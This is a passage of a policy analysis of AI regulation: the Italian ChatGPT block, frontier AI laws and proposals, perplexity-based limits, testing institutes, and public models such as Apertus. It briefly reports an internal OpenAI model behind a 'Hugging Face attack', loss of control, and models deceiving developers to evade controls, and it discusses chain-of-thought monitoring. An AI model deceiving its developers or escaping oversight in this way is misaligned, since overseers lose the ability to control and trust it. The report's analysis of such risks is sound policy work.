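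A 9% loss is far too large to be the direct cost of four weeks without a chatbot. If a firm is worth 15 years of profits, losing all its profit for four weeks would reduce its value by only about 0.5% (4 ÷ 52 ÷ 15). Either investors expected much longer restrictions, or something else went wrong for those firms that month. Prices did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Bertomeu and colleagues attribute this to lasting doubts about regulation, but it would also be expected if the block had not caused the fall. Their analysis weights firms by market value, so bad news at one large media or telecoms company could affect the result considerably.

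Bertomeu and colleagues got a similar result with only British firms as the comparison, which matters because France, Spain and Germany all announced investigations of ChatGPT in April. They also found that exposed firms had not reacted in the same way when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italy's debt in 2022. They say the figures bear on the potential long-term costs of restricting AI, not on damage that the Italian economy suffered.

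Their work on financial analysts is more convincing, because it compares people who were studying the same company at the same time. The sample was 177 analysts, about a third of them based in Italy, who covered 112 Italian firms. During the block, the likelihood that analysts in Italy issued a forecast fell by 10.9% relative to analysts abroad who covered the same firm. Italian public holidays in April might explain part of the drop. But the peer-reviewed version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), found that the drop was larger among analysts whose earlier reports looked more like AI-assisted writing, which holidays would not explain. Forecasts also became less accurate, and the gap between buying and selling prices for Italian shares widened, a sign that investors were less sure what the shares were worth. The paper's abstract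 does not mention the 9% fall in share prices.

In WashU's *A cautionary tale* (2023), Bertomeu criticised the Garante for acting without consultation or a cost-benefit analysis. His own paper concedes that it cannot measure welfare, because share prices leave out most of what consumers gain or lose, including privacy. A regulator that consulted for months before issuing an emergency order would also lose the speed that made this one effective. A better compromise would be to act first and publish an assessment of the costs within a few weeks.

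### How far the pressure reached

The Garante had leverage because OpenAI wanted its Italian users back and could regain them with measures such as an age check and an objection form, which cost little compared with the value of a national market. If the Garante had insisted that OpenAI retrain its models without Italians' data, the company might have stayed away for much longer. OpenAI left its existing models unchanged, even though the Garante's most serious complaint concerned their training.

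The block also did not halt the training of any model, so it does not show how a company would respond to an order to stop training, or whether such an order would work. Users could evade the block with a VPN, which is much easier to hide than a frontier training run.

Blocking a product also doesn't affect models that a company keeps for itself, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. To regulate those models, a government would need rules about what a company does on its own computers.

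## Laws that let frontier models proceed on conditions

A conditional law lets a company build and sell a frontier model as long as it meets stated requirements, such as testing the model, publishing a safety plan or reporting accidents. Governments already regulate aircraft and medicines this way. The EU, California, New York and Illinois now have such laws for frontier AI, and on 30 November 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed going further. Premise 4 of the case for a pause depends heavily on how well conditional laws can work, because they are the most developed alternative to pausing.

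Laws that let frontier models proceed on conditions grew out of promises AI companies made about their own conduct. In an "if-then commitment", a company promises to apply a stated safeguard or hold a model back if the model turns out to have some dangerous ability. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, admitted that these commitments were often vague and thinly justified. He defended them as first drafts that companies could improve with use, because mature research on AI risk might take decades. In March 2025 a California working group recommended published safety practices, whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and incident reports. Transformer's *California's surprisingly good AI policy report* noted that the package sounded a lot like SB 1047, a bill by Scott Wiener that the governor had vetoed. It also reported that Wiener was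 considering what to add to a new bill, SB 53.

### One model under four laws

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue trains a model in 2027 using 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The model would pass the EU's threshold 2% of the way through training and the American thresholds 20% of the way through. California reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and New York uses the same figure.

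| Law | In force | Threshold | Who checks | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 10²⁵ operations | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or recall of the model |
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 10²⁶ operations | The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general | $1 million per violation |
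| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |

The EU's duties start first. Once the developer knows that the model will pass the threshold, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. Before selling the model in Europe, the developer must test it, partly by having people try to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce any large-scale risks. The developer must also protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. A 2026 amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but not these duties.

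California requires a developer to publish a framework explaining how it limits catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The developer must also publish a report when it releases a model. Every three months, it must send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. This duty could cover a model that was never meant for sale, like the OpenAI model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, but a quarterly summary is far too slow to stop an attack that lasts a few days.

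Developers have 15 days to report an incident to California and 72 hours to report one to New York. California defines a reportable incident narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, which the July attack did not. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It is arguable whether the July attack meets those conditions.

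The state fines are small for a company of this size. It would take in $1 million in about 26 minutes, whereas the EU could fine it $600 million. Officials in California and New York also cannot stop the release. The New York legislature's original bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law does not.

Illinois's SB 315 is the third state law on frontier safety, and it appears to go further than the other two by requiring outside audits. Two California bills introduced in 2025 addressed who should do such audits. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and that developers with a certificate get some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, with rules on their independence. Neither would have given an auditor the power to block a model.

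SB 53 mainly requires developers to follow frameworks they write themselves, which gives them a reason to write vague ones. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models also capable of long autonomous work. Mowshowitz says Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for SB 53 alongside its main safety policy, and takes this as a sign that companies will give the state one account and keep another "for real". That may be too harsh, since a company can reasonably promise more than the law demands, but a regulator can enforce only the compliance document.

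### The Accord and the federal bill

The federal government has only a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. Six weeks later his administration still had not said how it would monitor the companies, as Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) noted. The Accord may still make it harder for the six companies to argue against an audit law, since they have accepted outside audits in principle.

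The most likely basis for such a law is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July. Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents* describes how the bill's requirements increase with a developer's size. Large developers would publish a safety framework and have an independent auditor check every year that they follow it. Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to hire a verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework itself was good enough, including for models used only inside the company. The imagined developer would probably be in this group. The government could also impose emergency restrictions if a catastrophe were imminent.

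The hardest dispute is over preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. As introduced, the bill would stop states from adding duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan proposed overriding only weaker state laws and letting stricter ones stand. Her new version would also require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

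At the start of December 2026, no federal statute overrides the state laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge such rules in court, and the Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement claiming that federal rules override some of them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers both actions and EPIC's argument that neither the president nor an agency can cancel a state law.

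Federal pressure has still weakened or blocked state AI legislation. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, a frontier AI bill with a $500 million revenue threshold passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)).

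Trahan will have to reintroduce her bill if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January. Democrats will control both houses of the next Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but overriding a veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators.

### Amodei's five principles

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the outline for a federal law that Amodei published on 30 November. Developers would assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security when they begin to train it or use it internally, as well as when they release it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. If the risk was unacceptable, regulators could block a release, internal use or the training itself.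 Only the EU's power to withdraw a model comes close, and it mainly concerns models on the market.

The third principle is embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Amodei explained in September that they could check whether staff follow the company's advertised training and security practices, and could examine the training process as well as the finished model (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would too (Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'*).

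According to Mowshowitz, neither company has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. Amodei compares the arrangement to bank supervision, but bank examiners work for the state and have a legal right to see the books, while an AI company can currently restrict its evaluators or dismiss them. A statute would fix most of this weakness, which is a good argument for putting the third principle into law.

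Fourth, developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a model much more capable than its predecessors to develop the next frontier model, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. The wait would limit recursive self-improvement even if AI researchers became extremely fast. If the rule applied to every model, a 60-day wait would allow at most six rounds of self-improvement a year, and a 90-day wait at most four. Training time would reduce both numbers. A company could evade the rule through a series of small upgrades, so the agency would have to compare each model with the last one whose waiting period had ended.

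The fifth principle concerns the pace of the whole frontier. Amodei would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He proposes this instead of a cap on computing power. An agency would set the thresholds, and he doesn't suggest what they should be.

Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and says that complying with a federal law should not protect a company from being sued, which is the opposite of the bargain in SB 813. Anthropic's lobbying is harder to reconcile with his essay. Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, reports that a draft bill from Anthropic that came to light in October would have overridden state laws. It also reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI thinks Anthropic's lobbyists are seeking minimal oversight. Legislators should judge Amodei's sincerity by which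 bills Anthropic supports in 2027.

### OpenAI's limits and how perplexity works

OpenAI published its proposal a few hours after Amodei's. The company wants developers to agree on limits to how far AI can exceed human intelligence, and to loosen them as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The first condition for going further would be monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing, for example by reading its chain of thought. OpenAI gives no specific role to government.

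The company would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1, their product is 0.01, and 0.01^(−1/4) is about 3.2. On average, the model's uncertainty was therefore about the same as in a choice among three equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of this number, here 1.15, called log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss.

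OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by Jakub Pachocki, gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. The recent model that began producing major results in mathematics scored about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1 across these models. Pachocki thinks small differences matter a lot at this level. He expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, though he says he does not know what they will be.

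Other companies can't directly compare their scores with these, because OpenAI measured its models on its private codebase, and another company's code may be easier or harder to predict. A shared set of secret texts would solve this problem, provided that no company had trained on them. Models also divide text into tokens differently, which affects their scores. Suppose a second model gives the same four-token text the same overall probability, 0.01, but splits it into two tokens. Its perplexity is 0.01^(−1/2) = 10, even though both models predicted the text equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference. Microsoft's AI chief has objected that laboratories' scores are not directly comparable, and researchers at Google DeepMind have objected that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set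 AI Safety Limits*).

A more serious problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A perplexity limit just beyond GPT-4 would therefore have allowed the step-by-step reasoning and much of the agent training that made later models much more capable. A limit on training computation, the measure the Future of Life Institute suggested for its 2023 pause, has the same gap.

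Perplexity still has an advantage over computation, because it improves when researchers find more efficient training methods, and a cap on computation would not account for those gains. Developers can also track it during a run and stop before they reach a limit. It would work best alongside tests of what the finished agent can do, and Pachocki proposes using it with other measurements.

Leaving the agreement to companies also raises a legal problem, because agreements between rivals to hold back their products are generally suspect under competition law. Amodei wrote in September that some forms of coordination between developers are "legally challenging" and need government support. So OpenAI's plan would probably need government help, even though it leaves the government out.

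### Who would do the testing

Amodei suggests that the US government's testing centre might set the thresholds. The centre, a small part of the Commerce Department, was until recently called CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) and is now CAISSI, with "Super Intelligence" in its name. Congress gives it $10 million a year, a few per cent of the cost of building one leading model. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that a loan brings this year's total to about $15 million, and that Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. Associated Press puts the American budget at one-eighth of the British one, apparently because it leaves out the loan. By either comparison, the British institute has roughly $80–90 million a year.

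A bill in the House would raise the American centre's budget to $20 million. Its sponsor, Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. Hiring is another obstacle. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the House that people with the right skills can easily earn more in industry (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*).

CAISI has good access to models. In May, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which testers need to learn what a model could do if misused. But the agreements are voluntary, and no company has to act on the results.

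The government has also weakened the centre. In April the White House removed the centre's new director after four days, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments. In November the centre still had no permanent head, and former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House.

The British tests have had more visible results. According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. The British institute has no power to block a model either, so its influence comes from skilled staff and good relations with the companies. This suggests that a well-funded, independent institute can achieve quite a lot without legal force, at least when companies are willing to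 cooperate.

Both institutes also face a technical problem. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and one of the two critics who called the 2023 letter misleading, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act. A tester who checks only the final result may see a correctly booked flight and miss a serious mistake the agent made while booking it. The grader in OpenAI's July tests had the same weakness.

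These laws have so far been enforced too little to judge how well they work. The EU has been able to fine frontier developers only since August, SB 53 is less than a year old, and New York's law has not yet taken effect. In the clearest case of a government blocking frontier models, the government did not use these laws. In 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The testing centre seems to have examined the Anthropic model days before it went offline, but Transformer concludes that the centre's findings had little influence and that advisers and business leaders whom the president listened to decided the outcome.

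### Capture, secrecy and lost innovation

Many people suspect that large companies ask for regulation because it hurts small ones. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that if the rules cover only laboratories with large legal teams, those laboratories will write them and shut everyone else out (Freedom Bunker). Economists call this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator. The suspicion has some basis here, since OpenAI's lobbyists support parts of the FRONTIER Act.

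But the objection is weaker against these rules, because they exempt the small companies that capture usually harms. A start-up with $10 million in revenue would have none of the large-developer duties in SB 53 and fall far below the top tier of the FRONTIER Act. It might face these duties later if it became a serious rival, but by then it could afford lawyers. Requiring every developer to get a licence would be much better for incumbents than these rules.

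Amuse on X considers a shortage of auditors a more plausible route to capture. If only three firms had a licence and each appointment took nine months, the delay would amount to a ban. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's audit office study the market every year for signs of this problem. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification, wants many competing verifiers and a government that can revoke the licence of any whose work fails in practice.

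Competition among verifiers would shorten the queue but might lower standards. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could shop among credit-rating agencies for a high rating on their mortgage securities. AI developers would have the same incentive if they chose and paid their own verifiers. The government could remove most of that incentive by assigning a verifier to each company. Representative Josh Gottheimer would go further and require the government to review the most advanced models itself, although the testing centre could hardly do that at its current size.

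Le Pogam also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who could switch it off. The criticism is fair, because a regulator might block a company for political reasons or approve a friend's model. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the administration is pushing to frame model safety as a national security matter that needs executive discretion and secrecy.

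The treatment of Mythos and Fable suggests that this danger exists even without a frontier law. The government blocked those models with powers designed for other purposes, and outsiders had to piece together who had decided and why. The FRONTIER Act would at least subject emergency restrictions to administrative review and limited judicial review. A good law would also require the regulator to publish its reasons, with any dangerous details removed, and would give the regulator a budget and leadership that a president could not easily change.

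The Accord and the companies' own policies have the opposite fault, which is that nobody can force a company to comply. Karnofsky suggests that critics should focus less on how rigorous such commitments are and more on how often companies revise them and whether companies resolve the questions left open. That made sense in 2024, but revision can also weaken a commitment, as when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Voluntary rules are therefore a good way to discover what works, but they do little to ensure that companies follow through, especially under pressure from rivals.

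The remaining objection is cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group expects from faster AI adoption, based on its own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, of which states enacted 131 in 2025 alone, so it is of very little use for estimating the cost of a few laws for the largest developers.

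The group's chief executive, Matt Schruers, has a better point about inconsistency. He told a Washington panel that some state laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data this needs (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). For frontier models, a common reporting form and deadline would remove much of the duplication without weakening any state's protections. On the same panel, Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, objected to an earlier proposal to freeze state laws on model development for three years, a period he called "a lifetime in AI".

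### When a condition becomes a pause

A conditional rule becomes a pause when it applies to training and no developer can meet the condition. Amodei's power to block training is therefore more relevant to a pause than anything in the American state laws.

A pause could also happen by accident if Congress underfunds the agency that tests models. If developers submit 15 models a year for approval and the agency can test only 10, the backlog grows by five a year. After two years, 10 models are waiting, and a new one would wait a year to be tested.

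If a regulator must show that a model is unacceptably dangerous, the developer may continue while the evidence is unclear, but if the developer must show that the model is safe, it has to wait. The evidence on frontier models is usually unclear, so who bears the burden of proof may matter more than where the threshold is. Amodei's testing rule seems to put the burden on the regulator, though his fifth principle shifts some of it to the developer. OpenAI's standard puts it on the developer, so taken literally it is the stricter of the two, although no law would enforce it.

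A developer can end a conditional pause, unlike a fixed halt, by solving the safety problem, which gives companies a reason to pay for the research. Someone still has to decide whether the solution works, and the company claiming to have found it will have billions of dollars at stake in that decision.

OpenAI's first condition could produce such a pause quite soon. Pachocki suggests that developers stop at an agreed limit until they reach a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors. He expects current methods of checking alignment to get worse as models improve. If the companies set the limit at 0.70 and reached it before anyone found a successor, they would have to stop pretraining better models, though they could keep improving the ones they had.

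## Public models and public computing in Switzerland and the United States

A law can stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, but it does little to get useful, unprofitable models built. Governments can fund such work, and three current programmes do so in different ways. Swiss public institutions trained their own language model, Apertus. In the United States, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers computing time for projects they propose, while the Department of Energy's Genesis Mission funds AI research on scientific goals chosen by the government. None of the three restricts frontier development. They matter to premise 4 because what the public would lose from a pause depends on how much of AI's public benefit requires ever better frontier models.

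### How Switzerland built Apertus

Researchers at two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters (weights) and the smaller has 8 billion. The Swiss AI Initiative, the programme behind the model, began with a grant of 20 million Swiss francs and more than 10 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one AI chip working for one hour) on the centre's Alps supercomputer. The grant covers 2025 to 2028, according to the ETH Board's *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. Swisscom, the country's largest telecoms company, also contributed (Swisscom, 2025). The money supports other models too, so Apertus cost less than the total.

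Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) trained Apertus on 15 trillion tokens of openly available text in 1,811 languages, about 40% of it not in English. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask AI crawlers to stay away. The team respected the requests in place in January 2025 and removed the same sites from earlier copies of the web. It also filtered out personal information and toxic text.

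The team also tried to stop the model from reciting its training data. The training algorithm left some tokens out of its error calculation, choosing them by a fixed rule based on the 50 tokens before each one. Identical copies of a passage therefore had the same gaps, and the model never learned to fill them from memory. This worked even for test passages that appeared 128 times in the data. It failed for some famous works, such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays, because copies with different line breaks had different gaps. The model reproduced most of the text of 22 of the 10,672 test passages.

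Anyone can download Apertus's weights, intermediate versions, training code and data-preparation scripts, and use them commercially. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are also free to download, but their developers do not publish the full training data. Outsiders can check whether a test question was in Apertus's training data, which nobody outside OpenAI could do for GPT-4.

### How good it is, and who uses it

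At launch, Apertus was well behind a company's open model of the same size on most tests. These are some of the scores that Hernández-Cano and colleagues report for the versions trained to answer users:

| Test | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 69.6 | 87.5 |
| Programming | 73.0 | 95.8 |
| Mathematics | 30.8 | 60.3 |
| Graduate-level science | 30.6 | 59.6 |
| Questions about Switzerland | 67.2 | 74.3 |
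| Translation into German from one variety of Romansh | 37.3 | 28.0 |

The science questions have four options, so guessing would earn about 25%. Meta's Llama also did better than Apertus, the Swiss model, on questions about Switzerland. Apertus did better at translating Romansh, the smallest of the country's four national languages, into German. The translations were scored by how closely their wording matched a reference version. Both models scored poorly from German into Romansh, with 15.2 for Apertus and 11.9 for Llama.

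The figure of 1,811 languages also needs some caution because it describes the pretraining data. The team used 149 languages in post-training, and its tests covered 94.

Some of the gap in mathematics and programming may come from post-training, since most of the other models had gone through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and Apertus had not. In Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, an engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss AI company that uses Apertus, estimated that the model was about two years behind the best American models when it launched.

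The Swiss team released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026, with image understanding and better reasoning and tool use. Liip, a Zurich agency that tested it for answering citizens' questions about the city, found that it followed instructions better and more often declined to answer when it lacked information. But its answers still too often included claims its sources did not support, and Liip has not used it for clients.

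The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate administrative documents without sending them to a commercial provider, which matters most to its migration office. CSCS (2026), the supercomputing centre, also reports that journalists at Bajour, a Basel news site, use it to search years of parliamentary transcripts for politicians who have changed their position. Researchers at EPFL have built medical models on it, and a public programme in Singapore adapted it to South-East Asian languages. By September 2026 people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times, but its community lead knew of only about 70 outside deployments. The number of deployments is a better measure of how much Apertus is used, although he will not have heard about all of them.

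### Six operations per parameter per token

A common estimate of the computation needed to train a language model is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, every parameter takes part in roughly two operations when the model makes its prediction, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards from the error takes about four more. For the larger Apertus:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

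The team's own, more detailed count is 6.74 × 10²⁴. Version 1.5 added another 2 trillion tokens, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). That brings the simple estimate to about 7.1 × 10²⁴, still below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ for its strictest duties.

Frontier developers rarely publish the two numbers used in the formula, so outsiders estimate from chip use instead. The Berkeley researcher William Fithian estimates that GPT-6 Astra used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, or at least 290 to 440 million chip hours. The Apertus team says its own run would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million chip hours. By these estimates, Astra used at least 33 to 50 times as much chip time. If OpenAI's chips did the same amount of work per hour as the Swiss ones, Astra needed 2 to 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The true figure is probably higher because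 OpenAI's chips are likely newer.

Alps is one of the ten fastest supercomputers in the world by one standard measure, but all 10,752 of its chips, running nothing else, would need three to five years to supply that much computing time. Switzerland therefore could not match Astra by giving its researchers a slightly bigger share of the machine.

### Computing time for American researchers

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024 and has since supported more than 800 projects with help from over 25 private partners. Granted AI's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*, written for grant applicants, reports about 900 participating research teams and educators across all 50 states. They use university supercomputers and companies' software and models.

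Researchers apply for resources in a monthly cycle, a lighter process than a normal grant competition. A project should take no more than 12 months. NSF publishes the project's title and a summary, and the lead researcher submits two short updates and a three-page final report. Some machines also have their own procedures. Georgia Tech's new Nexus, which NSF supported with $20 million, reserves at least 90% of its capacity for researchers across the country, who submit applications for peer review (CBS News' *Georgia Tech's new AI supercomputer could help advance medicine*). Nexus will also support NAIRR.

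The US sums are modest. NSF is paying $35 million over five years for a centre in San Diego to run NAIRR, and $5 million to expand a system in Texas that runs trained models for researchers. A related programme of regional computing hubs will cost $100 million. NSF's announcement of the new centre gives the number of projects, users and partners, but not the total computing hours. For comparison, the Swiss initiative's 2026 call for large grants, published by EPFL, lets one project request more than 500,000 GPU hours, enough to run 57 GPUs for a year.

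The announcement also doesn't mention any research findings from the 800 projects. There may be many, since the researchers have to file final reports, and NSF could easily publish a summary of them. Until it does, the number of projects is good evidence that researchers want the computing time, but only weak evidence that the public benefits much. That might matter in Congress. MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource* reports that NAIRR still lacks permanent legal status, although senators from both parties reintroduced a bill this year to provide it.

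### The Genesis Mission's goals and money

NAIRR mostly changes who can do AI research, while the Genesis Mission is also meant to change what researchers work on. President Trump created the mission by executive order in November 2025. It aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade by connecting the government's supercomputers, laboratories and data with AI. Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) describes the original list of 26 challenges, which has since grown to 33.

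More than 5,000 teams applied for the first awards. In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose 278 projects, 168 of them led by universities, 87 by national laboratories, 19 by companies and four by non-profits, according to *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The largest will receive $60 million over three years and aims to halve the time it takes to develop a nuclear reactor and the cost of operating one. Twelve more large awards, worth $159 million in total, followed in October. In one, a team at the University of California San Diego will expand a database of RNA structures to five times its size, so that others can train models to help engineer hardier crops. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) uses "Super Intelligence" for all of this work, meaning AI in general,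 including specialised scientific models, rather than a system far beyond the best humans.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Microsoft and Nvidia are among the 24 organisations that signed the first agreements to take part. Researchers who win awards can use the government's supercomputers, AI models from these partners, and software for building agents.

FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that about 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion and industry another $2.5 billion. The industry figure includes computing time and access to models, which probably cost the companies less than they would charge a customer. But both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would allow at most about $468 million for Genesis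 work in three of the department's offices. Neither chamber had passed a 2027 budget for the mission by its first anniversary.

The work so far has mostly been preparation. The department has opened its computing platform, and teams have cleaned up hundreds of datasets for AI models to use. Some of the projects have goals that outsiders could check fairly soon. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*, one team wants to cut parts of chip design from months to minutes, and another wants to save staff at a physics laboratory hundreds of hours a year. Doubling the productivity of American science will be much harder to check, because there is no agreed way to measure it. The department should choose a measure now, before anyone knows which one would make the mission look successful.

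### Neglected needs and dependence on a few firms

One argument for public provision is that companies build what enough customers will pay for. Romansh has only tens of thousands of speakers, so no company has much reason to collect text in six written varieties of it. The Swiss team collected this text, and its model translated Romansh better than Llama did. The RNA database is similar because its benefits go mainly to researchers who did not pay for it.

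The other argument concerns dependence. In Immo Invest's *A global centre for artificial intelligence*, ETH Zurich's vice-president for research, Christian Wolfrum, argues that AI should not be left to multinational companies alone. In 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block two Anthropic models, which gives other governments a more concrete reason to worry about relying on foreign AI. No outside company or government can switch off a copy of Apertus that runs on a canton's own servers. Switzerland still depends on outside chip suppliers, however, since the Alps supercomputer runs on Nvidia chips and its successor will need a supplier too.

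The Genesis Mission may even increase dependence on companies, because scientists who organise their work around a company's model will have to pay for it or rebuild when the donated access ends. The department could reduce this risk by requiring each project to show that it can switch to another model, which would be a small burden for most.

### Whether public models are worth having

The evidence that public models fall behind is strong in the Swiss case, and the Apertus team does not really dispute it. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said that Apertus was "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Its users more often choose between Apertus and a free model like Llama or Qwen than between Apertus and Astra. A government that only wanted a good Romansh translator could probably get one more cheaply by training Llama or Qwen a little further. It would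 lose the ability to inspect the original training data, which matters a lot to AI researchers but perhaps little to people who need a residence permit translated.

The Swiss team has also published its Romansh training data. Any company can use it to improve its own model, so the data may help Romansh speakers more in the long run than Apertus does.

Some would rather spend the money on access to private models, as the Genesis Mission largely does. Suppose, using invented figures, that a public model costs $40 million and saves its users $2 for every million tokens they would otherwise have bought from a company. It would pay for itself after 20 trillion tokens, or about 20 billion pages, more than 2,000 for every resident of Switzerland. It would have perhaps two or three years to process that many before it was badly out of date. Saving money is therefore a poor reason to train a national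 model. Better reasons are to keep sensitive documents under public control, to let researchers study how a model was made, and to train people who know how to make one.

Regulators need staff who understand frontier training, and the American testing centre has trouble hiring them. A few dozen people who have trained a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch are useful to a government even if hardly anyone uses the model.

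### Whether public computing speeds up the race

Apertus is too small to put pressure on OpenAI or Google. Its team published methods that made training 30 to 40% more efficient in tests on small models. Frontier developers are free to use these methods, but they employ many people to look for such gains, so the methods probably make little difference to them.

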